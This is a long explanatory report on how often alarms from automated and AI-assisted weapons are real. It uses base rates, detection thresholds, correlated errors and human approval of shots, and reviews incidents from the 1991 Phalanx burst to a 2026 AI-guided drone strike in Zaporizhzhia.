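Suppose 2,000 harmless objects pass the depot turret every day, mostly lorries, staff, foxes and litter, and one real intruder comes every 100 days. The turret detects 99 per cent of intruders and reports 0.1 per cent of harmless objects as threats. These rates count each object once, however many pictures the camera takes of it, and they cover every kind of mistake, whether the turret mistakes a box or a lost driver for a threat.

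A turret that mistakes 0.1 per cent of 2,000 harmless objects a day for threats raises two false alarms a day, or 200 in 100 days. If one intruder comes in that time and the turret has a 99 per cent chance of detecting it, on average about one alarm in 203 is real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any numbers. A test can measure how often threats set off the alarm, but somebody deciding whether to shoot needs to know how often an alarm means a threat. Write T for a threat, H for a harmless object and A for an alarm. The chance that an object is a threat and sets off the alarm is P(T) × P(A|T), where P(A|T) means the chance of an alarm given a threat. The same chance is also P(A) × P(T|A). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives:

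P(T|A) = P(T) × P(A|T) ÷ P(A)

An alarm can come from a threat or from a harmless object, so P(A) is P(T) × P(A|T) + P(H) × P(A|H). The *base rate*, P(T), is the share of real threats among all the objects the system sees. At the depot it is one in 200,001, or about 0.000005:

P(T|A) = (0.000005 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000005 × 0.99 + 0.999995 × 0.001) = 0.0049, or 1 in 203

Detecting more intruders would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the turret caught every intruder, only one alarm in 201 would be real. Reducing its mistakes about harmless objects would help much more. At an error rate of one in a million, the turret would raise one false alarm every 500 days on average, or 0.2 per 100 days. With 0.99 real alarms expected per 100 days, about 83 per cent of its alarms (0.99 ÷ 1.19) would be real.

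A thousand times more intruders would raise the share of correct alarms as much as a thousand times fewer errors. If ten intruders came every day, the original turret with its 0.1 per cent error rate would also be right in 83 per cent of its alarms. The same gun could therefore be right in most of its alarms on a front line and wrong in nearly all of them at a depot.

People tend to ignore how common real threats are when they judge such cases, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only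 about 2 per cent would be. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than the detection rate does. Axelsson's figures were assumed rather than measured, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) separates the two effects in a newer example from computer security. It describes a 1,600-fold drop in the *precision* of a detector called MAGIC, meaning the share of its alarms that were real. A change in the base rate accounted for a factor of 280, and the detector's reduced ability to pick out attacks accounted for a factor of only 5.7. The paper measures that ability by dividing precision by the base rate, a ratio called *lift*. The depot turret has a very high lift of 985, which means an object that sets off its alarm is 985 times as likely to be a threat as an average object. But only one in 200,001 objects is a threat,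 so only one in 203 of the turret's alarms is real.

The turret is much more reliable when it doesn't fire than when it does. It misses one intruder in 100, so if one intruder comes every 100 days, it misses one about every 27 years.

### Moving the threshold

The depot could get fewer false alarms by raising the threshold, at the price of missing more intruders. Suppose a very long trial of the turret gave these results:

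| Threshold | Intruders detected | Harmless objects reported as threats | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 20 a day | 1 in 2,003 |
| 0.60 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 a day | 1 in 203 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 days | 1 in 23 |
| 0.90 | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 days | 1 in 4.3 |
| 0.97 | 20% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 days | 1 in 2 |

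The strictest threshold reaches the error rate of one in a million, but the turret then misses four intruders in five. No threshold in the table reaches that error rate and still catches 99 per cent of intruders, so doing both would take a better recogniser.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. Each threshold is one point on the curve. A system that never raises an alarm is at the bottom left corner, and one that raises an alarm at everything is at the top right. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal between those corners. A useful recogniser's curve rises steeply from the bottom left and stays well above the diagonal. Changing the threshold moves the turret along its curve, while a better recogniser or sensor raises the curve.

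Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. The curve through the depot's five points has an AUC above 0.999, yet 202 out of 203 alarms are false at the setting the depot uses. The AUC averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent, but the depot could not tolerate a false positive rate above 0.1 per cent.

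*Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial control systems, makes this point about AUC and therefore measures the burden of alarms separately. *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance* (Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2022) recommends a different curve for cameras that guard perimeters, which plots precision against the share of intruders detected. That curve would make the depot's problem obvious, since precision at the current setting is 0.5 per cent.

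### When firing is justified

Which point on the curve is best depends on how bad each mistake is. Let C1 be the cost of shooting something harmless, C2 the cost of sparing a threat, and p the probability that the object is a threat. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C2. Firing is the better choice only if:

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

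Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and so:

p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If shooting something harmless is as bad as sparing a threat, the turret should fire at anything more likely than not to be a threat. If it is 1,000 times worse, the turret should fire only when the probability that the object is a threat exceeds 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

Only one in 203 of the depot's alarms is a real threat, which is far below that. Firing on them would make sense only if sparing a threat were more than 202 times worse than shooting something harmless. The improved turret also falls short, because 83 per cent is enough only if shooting something harmless is less than about five times as bad as sparing a threat. To reach 99.9 per cent at this gate while still detecting 99 per cent of intruders, the turret could mistake no more than one harmless object in about 200 million for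 a threat. That is one false alarm in roughly 277 years, a rate that would itself be hard to test.

On a warship, by contrast, failing to fire may be the worse mistake. If letting a missile through were 100 times worse than shooting down something harmless, the crew should fire once the probability that the object is a missile passes about 1 per cent. This is part of why a gun such as Phalanx can reasonably fire on evidence that would be far too weak for a turret guarding a gate.

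C1 is hard to estimate because it depends on which harmless thing the turret shoots. Shooting a cardboard box wastes some ammunition, provided nobody is standing behind it, while shooting a lost driver kills someone. Since an alarm could be either, C1 has to be an average over the harmless things that set off alarms. If nine in ten of them are boxes and one is a person, C1 is about a tenth of what it would be if all of them were people. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 for people then becomes 100 to 1 for alarms, and the required probability drops to 99 per cent, which is still far above what the depot's turret achieves.

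The formula also assumes that the only choices are to fire or do nothing, and that firing works. A floodlight, a loudspeaker or a guard with a torch weakens the case for firing, because each can reveal the mistake while doing little harm.

It is tempting to use the confidence score as p and set the threshold at 0.999. That would be wrong even for a well-calibrated recogniser. Suppose the developers checked its scores on a test set in which half the objects were threats, and that a score of 0.9999 there meant odds of 9,999 to 1 that the object was a threat. At the gate, harmless objects outnumber threats by 200,000 to 1. If each kind of object looks the same at the gate as it did in the test, the odds become:

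9,999 ÷ 200,000 = about 1 to 20, so p is about 4.8 per cent

So an object whose score seems to clear the 99.9 per cent requirement easily is probably harmless. The depot's scores are also for the label "person" rather than "threat".

### Ten looks at the same box

One response to doubtful alarms is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies for computer networks that wait for further signals before acting, because acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. For a turret, waiting mostly means taking more pictures, which add much less evidence than they seem to.

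Suppose the recogniser has a 1 per cent chance of error each time it looks at a harmless object. If ten looks were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 10^20. At 2,000 objects a day, this would happen about once in 10,000 times the age of the universe. If instead whatever misled the recogniser at one look misled it at all ten, the chance that all ten were wrong would still be 1 per cent, and the depot would get 20 false alarms a day.

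The single-look error rate cannot show where between these extremes a real turret lies. (The true figure could be even lower than one in 10^20 if one wrong look made the next less likely to be wrong, but there is little reason to expect that of a camera staring at a box.) What matters is the chance of a second error given a first. If each wrong look has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, all ten are wrong for:

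0.01 × 0.9^9 = 0.0039, or about 0.4 per cent of objects

That is forty times smaller than 16 per cent and far larger than one in 10^20. The important comparison for the depot is with the original 1 per cent, and nine more looks have removed only about three fifths of those errors.

It is slightly more realistic to assume that some objects are much more confusing than others. Suppose one harmless object in 1,000 looks so much like a crawling person that the recogniser gets it wrong every time, and that the recogniser makes random errors on 0.9 per cent of its looks at everything else. The average error is still 1 per cent per look. Ten looks remove nearly all the random errors but none of the persistent ones, so the recogniser still gets 0.1 per cent of harmless objects wrong, and a hundred looks would not improve on that. The depot's rule of five looks in eight gives the same result. Random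 errors would satisfy the rule for only about one object in 300 million, so nearly all of the two false alarms a day come from objects like the box.

Lohani and colleagues ran two detection systems on film of fenced sites at five frames a second and varied how long each system had to raise the alarm after an intruder appeared. One used YOLO v2, an older object detector trained on pictures of people standing up. It caught many more of the intruders who crawled or rolled when it had ten seconds instead of one, because some of them eventually stood up. But it also mistook a vertical sign board for an intruder, and extra time did not correct the error because the sign board looked the same in every frame.

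### Rates from the subway and the fence

New York's police tested AI-based weapons scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. In 30 days, the police did 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false positives and found 12 knives and no guns, according to official counts reported in ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* and by CBS News.

The published false positive rate was 4.29 per cent, which is the 118 false alarms divided by all 2,749 scans. A commentary from Roosevelt House, a policy institute at Hunter College in New York, divided the 118 by the 130 alarms instead and gave the rate as 90 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives a passenger's risk of a pointless search, while the second is the chance that an alarm an officer has just heard is false. A "false positive rate" quoted for a gun is ambiguous unless the source specifies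 which calculation it used.

The 90 per cent figure for false alarms may be too low, because the police would not say whether the 12 knives were illegal or ordinary pocket knives that passengers may carry. If only guns count, every alarm was false. The pilot also gives no detection rate for guns, because nobody knows whether any passed through unnoticed. At the pilot's false alarm rate of 4.29 per cent, the depot turret would raise 86 false alarms a day, but this comparison is rough because the scanner checks passengers at close range, while the turret's camera watches a road.

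Tests of perimeter cameras are closer to the depot's situation. The British government built i-LIDS, a library of film, to test software that raises alarms from security cameras. One part shows a "sterile zone" between two fences, where any person counts as an intruder. The Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) lists intruders who walk, run, crawl, roll, drag themselves along or carry a ladder, and distractions that include foxes, rabbits, birds, shadows and a bag.

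The official test combined the detection rate r and the precision p (here the share of alarms that are real) into one score:

F = (1 + α) × r × p ÷ (r + α × p)

The recall bias, α, sets how much detection counts relative to precision. For the sterile zone it was 0.65 if the software was to alert a guard at once, and 75 if it only had to start a recording for somebody to check later. A hypothetical system that detects 99 per cent of intruders, with half its alarms false, would score 0.62 for live alerts and 0.98 for recording. One that detects 80 per cent, with one alarm in twenty false, would score 0.88 and 0.80, so which system is better depends on the job. The choice of α weighs the harm of each kind of error, as the rule for firing does, and the Home Office evidently thought false alarms mattered much more when a guard had to respond to them. It kept the pass marks secret, so buyers could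 not work out a product's false alarm rate from the fact that it had passed.

The government stopped distributing the film in November 2014, according to its since-withdrawn guidance page, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*. Lohani and colleagues still used it in 2022, calling it the only dataset dedicated to detecting intrusions. Their test portion contained about 20 hours of film and 216 intrusions, or about one every six minutes, which is roughly 25,000 times the rate at the depot.

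This makes the published precision look far better than it would be in use. The second system they tested, their own, learns how a scene normally looks and reports whatever does not fit. On film from the first camera, with ten seconds to respond, it detected 91 per cent of intrusions, and 92 per cent of its alarms were real. Those percentages imply about nine false alarms in ten and a half hours, or 20 a day. At that rate, with one intruder in 100 days at the depot, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. This is a rough extrapolation from two rounded percentages and a short stretch of film full of distractions, and newer software may well do better.

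The measured error rate also depends on how testers count alarms. The system that used YOLO v2 often lost sight of an intruder and found him again, and it raised a new alarm each time. The official i-LIDS rules treat alarms more than ten seconds after an intruder appears as false, even if he is still there. Under those rules, the system's precision on the first camera was 26 per cent. When Lohani and colleagues stopped penalising repeated alarms about a real intruder, precision on the same film rose to 74 per cent. On the second camera, the system raised no false alarms outside the intrusions. That film lasted just under ten hours, which is too short to rule out a rate of two false alarms a day, because a turret with that rate would go ten hours without one about 44 per cent of the time.

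To work out what share of the Bullfrog armed turret's alarms are real, a buyer would need the number of false alarms in a day of normal operation and an estimate of how often real drones come, as well as the claimed false negative rate.

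## What has happened when real weapons met harmless or friendly objects?

In five incidents between 1991 and 2026, a naval gun fired at a decoy, two missile crews fired on friendly aircraft, a laser reportedly brought down a party balloon, and a drone killed three civilians on its way to a petrol station. Only the naval gun was an automated turret, and it used radar instead of a camera. We can't calculate an error rate from these incidents, because nobody counted the harmless objects that the same weapons left alone. Most of the mistakes that investigators have explained had causes other than a poor recogniser.

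### A gun that fired at a decoy

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi-held territory when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. Missouri also released chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar and draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles off Missouri's port side with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The Phalanx fired a burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds hit Missouri.

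Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a study of exposure to depleted uranium, Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. The rounds had lost most of their energy by then, and all but one bounced off. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth.

The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the burst in the afternoon. In that version, Jarrett did not fire during the pre-dawn Silkworm attack because the missile was out of range of the ship's gun. Later, after Gloucester had left, another British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned that a missile was probably coming. There was no missile, but Missouri released chaff in response to the warning, and Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

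The Pentagon's report places the burst during the engagement with the Silkworm and mentions no second alert. It is the more reliable source because it is the official account and draws on the memory of a senior officer who was aboard, so the gun most likely fired during the real attack. Some doubt remains because the report gives the incident only one paragraph, and The War Zone's sequence is more detailed. If The War Zone is right, a false alarm raised by a person led to the gun's false alarm.

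In both versions, the gun fired without anyone approving the shot, because the crew had already put the Phalanx into automatic mode. The Pentagon says that the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. That may be correct, since a cloud of chaff soon drifts no faster than the wind, and the gun should fire only at fast objects closing on its ship. The gun may also have worked as designed, with the chaff happening to meet its criteria for a target, since chaff is made to create false radar readings and the gun used radar.

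The target was worthless, and all the damage was to what was behind it. Neither account describes a check for friendly ships in the line of fire. The depot's threat rules include no such check either, so they would let the turret shoot at the box even if a lorry driver was asleep in his cab behind it.

### A Tornado that did not answer

A US Army Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait at 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. Their aircraft was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet towards Ali Al Salem air base.

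The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an object coming directly towards them, marked as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

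The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors identified by the British board of inquiry, none of which was a Patriot malfunction. Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer IFF. Its criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

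The missing IFF reply involved problems on both the Tornado and the battery. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working on the battery but had a fault on the Tornado, most likely a power supply failure. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but the cockpit might not have displayed such a failure. The ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It may have failed to reply for hours without anybody noticing. All the coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, a power failure could have disabled both modes, and the ministry's summary does not settle whether the Tornado would have answered a Mode 1 query.

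A missing IFF reply is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that most of the depot's alarms are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery for every anti-radiation missile, and that IFF has failed on one aircraft in 100. Ten friendly aircraft then fail to answer for every missile. Suppose also that every missile meets the battery's flight criteria and that IFF failure is unrelated to how an aircraft flies. If the criteria are so loose that one friendly aircraft in ten meets them, there will be one false alarm for every real one. If only one in 100 meets them, there will be 0.1 false alarms for every real one, so about 91 per cent of alarms will be real. Loose criteria are much less dangerous when IFF is reliable, but this battery had loose criteria and met an aircraft whose IFF had failed.

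The board blamed the rules of engagement and the training, and did not accuse the Patriot crew of breaking any rule. The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognising false alarms.

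The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting helps more with a landing aircraft than with the depot's box, because the aircraft soon does something a missile would not. But a crew that waits to see whether a missile turns away loses the chance to stop it if it doesn't, and a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew.

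Other people might have prevented the accident before the crew had its minute to decide. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The procedures for returning aircraft did not consider where the Patriots were. A pilot whose IFF had failed could follow a special procedure, but only if he knew about the failure, and the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

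The RAF commander who reviewed the findings asked for an IFF challenge and reply with every aircraft after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every kind of IFF failure. Neither change modifies the Patriot, but they would have helped because the battery's classification depended on IFF equipment in another force's aircraft.

### Two Super Hornets coming home

On 22 December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two of the Navy's own F/A-18F Super Hornets as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet watched a missile change course towards them and ejected before it hit. Rescuers picked them both up. The pilot of the second jet, about a minute behind, lit the afterburners, and a second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

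The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the investigation that the Navy released in December 2025. Gettysburg's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the area. They had reason to expect missiles, because the carrier group had launched its first strikes on Yemen hours earlier and was under attack in return. It had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones, with reports of more drones in the air, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. An aircraft approaching a carrier to land also flies towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile would.

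Several systems that should have identified the jets were not working properly:

- The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the cruise, sometimes showing stale information or failing to match replies to radar tracks. The sailors on watch did not know that it was out of action, although it would have identified the Super Hornets correctly.
- Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.
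- The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

Some of these faults came from software. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships other than Gettysburg, and that the Navy had found a number of faults in the code of Aegis, the system that manages tracks and weapons on its larger warships. The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown. These were faults in passing and matching data, though, and nobody has reported that a learned classifier mistook a jet for a missile. It is unclear from The War Zone's account whether software or a sailor first labelled the track a missile.

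The investigation still blamed the captain for the shot. It called his decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" and said that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team had been unable to help him regain it. The crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy's summary, quoted by Janes, cites insufficient integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen.

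The published accounts don't include how long the captain had before he fired. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on what the group had listed as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, which was too late for both jets because they were only a minute apart.

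Like the Patriot battery, Gettysburg treated a friendly aircraft as a missile when it received no usable IFF reply from the aircraft. The fault was on the Tornado in 2003 and on the ship's side in 2024, but in both cases the people deciding whether to fire could not tell a broken identification system from an enemy that had none. The British board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, while the Navy found that the captain had enough information to hold fire. The Navy was judging its own people and equipment, and it withheld the names and punishments, so an outsider cannot easily check how it divided the blame.

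### The party balloon at El Paso

In early February 2026, operators near El Paso, Texas, used a counter-drone laser on an object they thought belonged to a Mexican drug cartel. An unnamed US official later said it appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Of the five cases, this is the closest to the depot's box, because a light, harmless object drifted into view and a person or a system took it for a threat.

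Accounts differ on who fired the laser and what it hit. NPR's official said that Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, fired it with the Pentagon's permission. CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* also reports that the border agency fired, after training by the military, and cites several unnamed sources who said it shot "at least one" balloon. *US Military Used New Laser Weapon To Shoot Down a Party Balloon* relays a Fox News report in which an official said that the military shot the balloon. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), reports that the border agency fired but hit nothing. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a cartel drone and announced that the threat was over.

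The border agency probably fired an Army laser at a balloon. Altman (2026), in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example Of Drone Defense*, cites press reports that the Army had lent the agency the weapon, a LOCUST made by AeroVironment. A loan would explain why some officials said the military fired the laser. But every account of the balloon comes from anonymous sources.

Nobody has published what the laser's software reported. Scientific American's *How antidrone lasers work* quotes a press release in which the maker's counter-drone unit says the software helps with "tracking, identifying, and engaging" targets. If the software labelled the balloon a drone, El Paso is a real example of the depot's mistake. The mistake was the operator's if the software only kept the laser pointed at a target he had chosen. The accounts also omit how long the operators watched the object.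 They probably had more time than a Patriot crew, because a balloon moves only as fast as the wind.

Many drones fly near the border, which may have made the operators quicker to assume that an object was one. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, or almost 150 a day. Some of those detections may have been birds or balloons.

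The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace around El Paso for several hours, and medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. It did so because of a dispute over whether the laser was safe for passing aircraft, so a shot at a real drone could have had the same result. The official review that followed also dealt with flight safety and did not explain why anyone shot at a balloon. WTOP News' *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026) reports that the FAA declared the lasers safe in April after a demonstration and signed an agreement with the Pentagon, but neither has disclosed the agreement's safeguards.

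On 26 February, two weeks after the closure, the military used a laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away, to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to Customs and Border Protection. This time the target really was a drone, and the mistake, as with the lorry driver at the depot, was treating it as a threat. A phone call between the two agencies might have prevented this, though better pictures might not have. Members of Congress blamed poor coordination.

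The military has since used the laser more often. Officials told CBS News that it brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks from 25 August (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026), but a count of successful shots doesn't give the rate of mistakes.

### A drone looking for propane tanks

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flying towards a target in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other civilians. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it got close, it chose the exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognise and strike them.

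On this account, the harm did not depend on a misclassification. The recogniser may have correctly identified a propane tank. People had decided that a petrol station in a city was worth attacking, and had given the drone a class of object to look for there. The drone hit the wall because of a steering failure. If it had flown perfectly, it would have exploded among propane tanks, which could have killed more people.

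Kramer's account does not mention anything that the drone had been trained to avoid. A weapon with AI can base its decisions only on things that somebody has prepared it to detect, so one that recognises propane tanks but has no class for bystanders will not call off a strike because a student is running past. This limits an argument Kramer also reports, that such weapons are safer than shells or unguided bombs because they can make a decision before they strike.

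If the investigators are right, nobody could have stopped the attack once the drone was on its way. Recovered drones of this kind had no antennas, which is partly why Ukrainian commanders suspected they were working without a pilot. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which are sold commercially for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the 6 July attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain pictures it used to navigate and the code listing its types of target.

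The evidence is more detailed than usual for such a claim, but it comes mainly from one side of the war. Ukrainian officials and a forensic team examined the wreckage, and Kramer cites no independent inquiry. Nvidia confirmed that the Times's photographs showed its product, which establishes what computer the drones carried but not what target it selected. The words "most likely" also mean the target may have been something else. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) repeated the story on 24 August without adding evidence.

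How well the recogniser worked does not affect whether attacking a petrol station is lawful or who is legally responsible for these deaths.

### Where each mistake came from

The table lists the border agency's drone as a separate case. "Rules" means the criteria and permissions people set in advance. "Missing data" means information that existed, or should have, but did not reach the weapon or its crew.

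| Case | Software and equipment | Rules | Missing data | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, 1991 | The gun "malfunctioned", cause not given | Automatic mode let it fire with a friendly ship nearby | None reported | The crew had set the gun to automatic |
| Patriot, 2003 | No reported fault in the Patriot; probable power failure in the Tornado's IFF | Very broad missile criteria; weak rules of engagement | No IFF reply, no Mode 1 codes, poor link to headquarters | Training stressed speed and trust; planners ignored the Patriots' positions |
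| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faults in Aegis, IFF and Link 16 | Procedures existed, but the crew did not follow them | Friendly identities and warnings about failed equipment | The captain chose to fire; others were slow to stop him |
| Balloon, El Paso, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Operators reportedly took a balloon for a drone |
| Border agency's drone, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Apparently, whose drone it was | Poor coordination between agencies, according to lawmakers |
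| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | The drone hit a wall; its recogniser may have been right | Reportedly trained to strike propane tanks | None reported | Operators chose a petrol station |

The columns overlap because people write the broad rules and leave faulty data links unrepaired, so nearly every case could go in the last column. The distinction is still useful because different failures need different fixes. For example, the Patriot would still have lacked its Mode 1 codes with better training pictures, and the border agency's drone would have gone unidentified even under tighter missile criteria.

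None of these accounts describes a camera-guided turret shooting a harmless object. El Paso comes closest, but the role its software played is unknown. This is weak evidence that such a shooting has never happened. The Tornado and Super Hornet cases led to inquiries because two men died in the first and the Navy lost a jet in the second, but an army whose turret shot a cardboard box would have little reason to tell anyone.

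## Does a person who approves each shot catch the mistake?

A guard who has to approve each shot will catch many of the recogniser's mistakes. How many depends mainly on whether he can get information the recogniser did not use. In experiments, people followed a machine's wrong advice in anywhere from about one in twelve cases to two in three. Even a careful guard at the depot would approve some wrong shots, because he gets about 200 false alarms for every real one.

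### What the guard needs

To do better than the recogniser, the guard needs more information than the cropped image it provides. A view of the whole scene, a second camera, or a colleague on the radio who can say whether anyone has gone outside would help.

He also needs time, and at this gate he has almost two minutes, because the box is 94 metres away and moving at 0.8 metres a second. That is about twice as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003. He can switch on a floodlight and watch. But two false alarms a day is an average, and a wind that blows one box loose will blow others loose too. If he gets ten alarms in an hour, or watches the gates of twenty depots, he will have much less time for each.

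A guard who has practised only on film of attackers will expect an attacker whenever the alarm sounds. At this depot, most of the training film should show the boxes, foxes and lost drivers that usually set off the alarm.

Finally, the guard must be free to refuse. He may apply the rule for when firing is justified to the consequences for himself instead of those for the depot. If he expects ten times as much trouble for letting an intruder in as for approving a wrong shot, he will approve anything he thinks has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being a threat. His refusal must also stop the gun, a safeguard that failed in a similar case at an American school.

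### Two false alarms a day

The turret raises two false alarms a day. If the guard approves 5 per cent of them, the turret fires at something harmless once every ten days on average. If he approves only 0.1 per cent, that falls to once every 500 days.

Suppose each guard also approves the shot for 95 per cent of the real intruders that the turret reports. Each then approves an average of 0.94 justified shots in 100 days. The guard who approves 5 per cent of false alarms also approves ten wrong shots in that time, so only about one in 12 of his shots is at a real threat. The better guard approves 0.2 wrong shots, so about 82 per cent of his shots are at real threats.

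That is still below the 99.9 per cent the depot would need if shooting something harmless were 1,000 times worse than sparing a threat.

With a human on the loop, the same calculation applies to the false alarms that the guard fails to stop, including any that occur while he is asleep, using the toilet or looking at a frozen screen.

### The same poor picture

A depot manager might test the guard on film of ordinary harmless objects and find that he mistakes 0.1 per cent of them, or one in 1,000, for an intruder. The recogniser also gets one in 1,000 wrong. The two rates can be multiplied only if the guard's mistakes are independent of the recogniser's. In that case, both would be wrong about one object in a million, which at 2,000 objects a day is one wrong shot in 500 days.

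Multiplying the guard's error rate by the recogniser's works only if their mistakes are independent. But on duty, the only harmless objects the guard sees are those that have already misled the recogniser. An object that looks enough like a crawling person to mislead software will often mislead a human too, especially if both are judging the same image of 21 by 13 pixels.

Suppose four in five false alarms look plainly harmless to the guard, who approves 0.1 per cent of those, and the fifth looks like a person, so that he approves half of them. Overall he approves:

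0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1008, or about 10 per cent

That is one wrong shot every five days, a hundred times as many as the multiplication predicted. Taking more care over the easy cases would not help, since the hard ones cause nearly all the wrong shots. A guard at the gate with a torch would help a lot, but a second guard at the same screen would probably add little because the same cases would be hard for both guards.

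By the Johnson criteria, which give a rough estimate, an observer has about an 87 per cent chance of recognising what kind of object the box is at 100 metres. The depot's instruction for doubtful cases may matter as much as the guard's eyesight. If he approved the shot whenever he could not tell, he would approve about 13 per cent of false alarms, which means a wrong shot every four days. If he refused whenever he could not tell, he would avoid those shots but also refuse shots at some real intruders.

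### Two chances to spare a hospital

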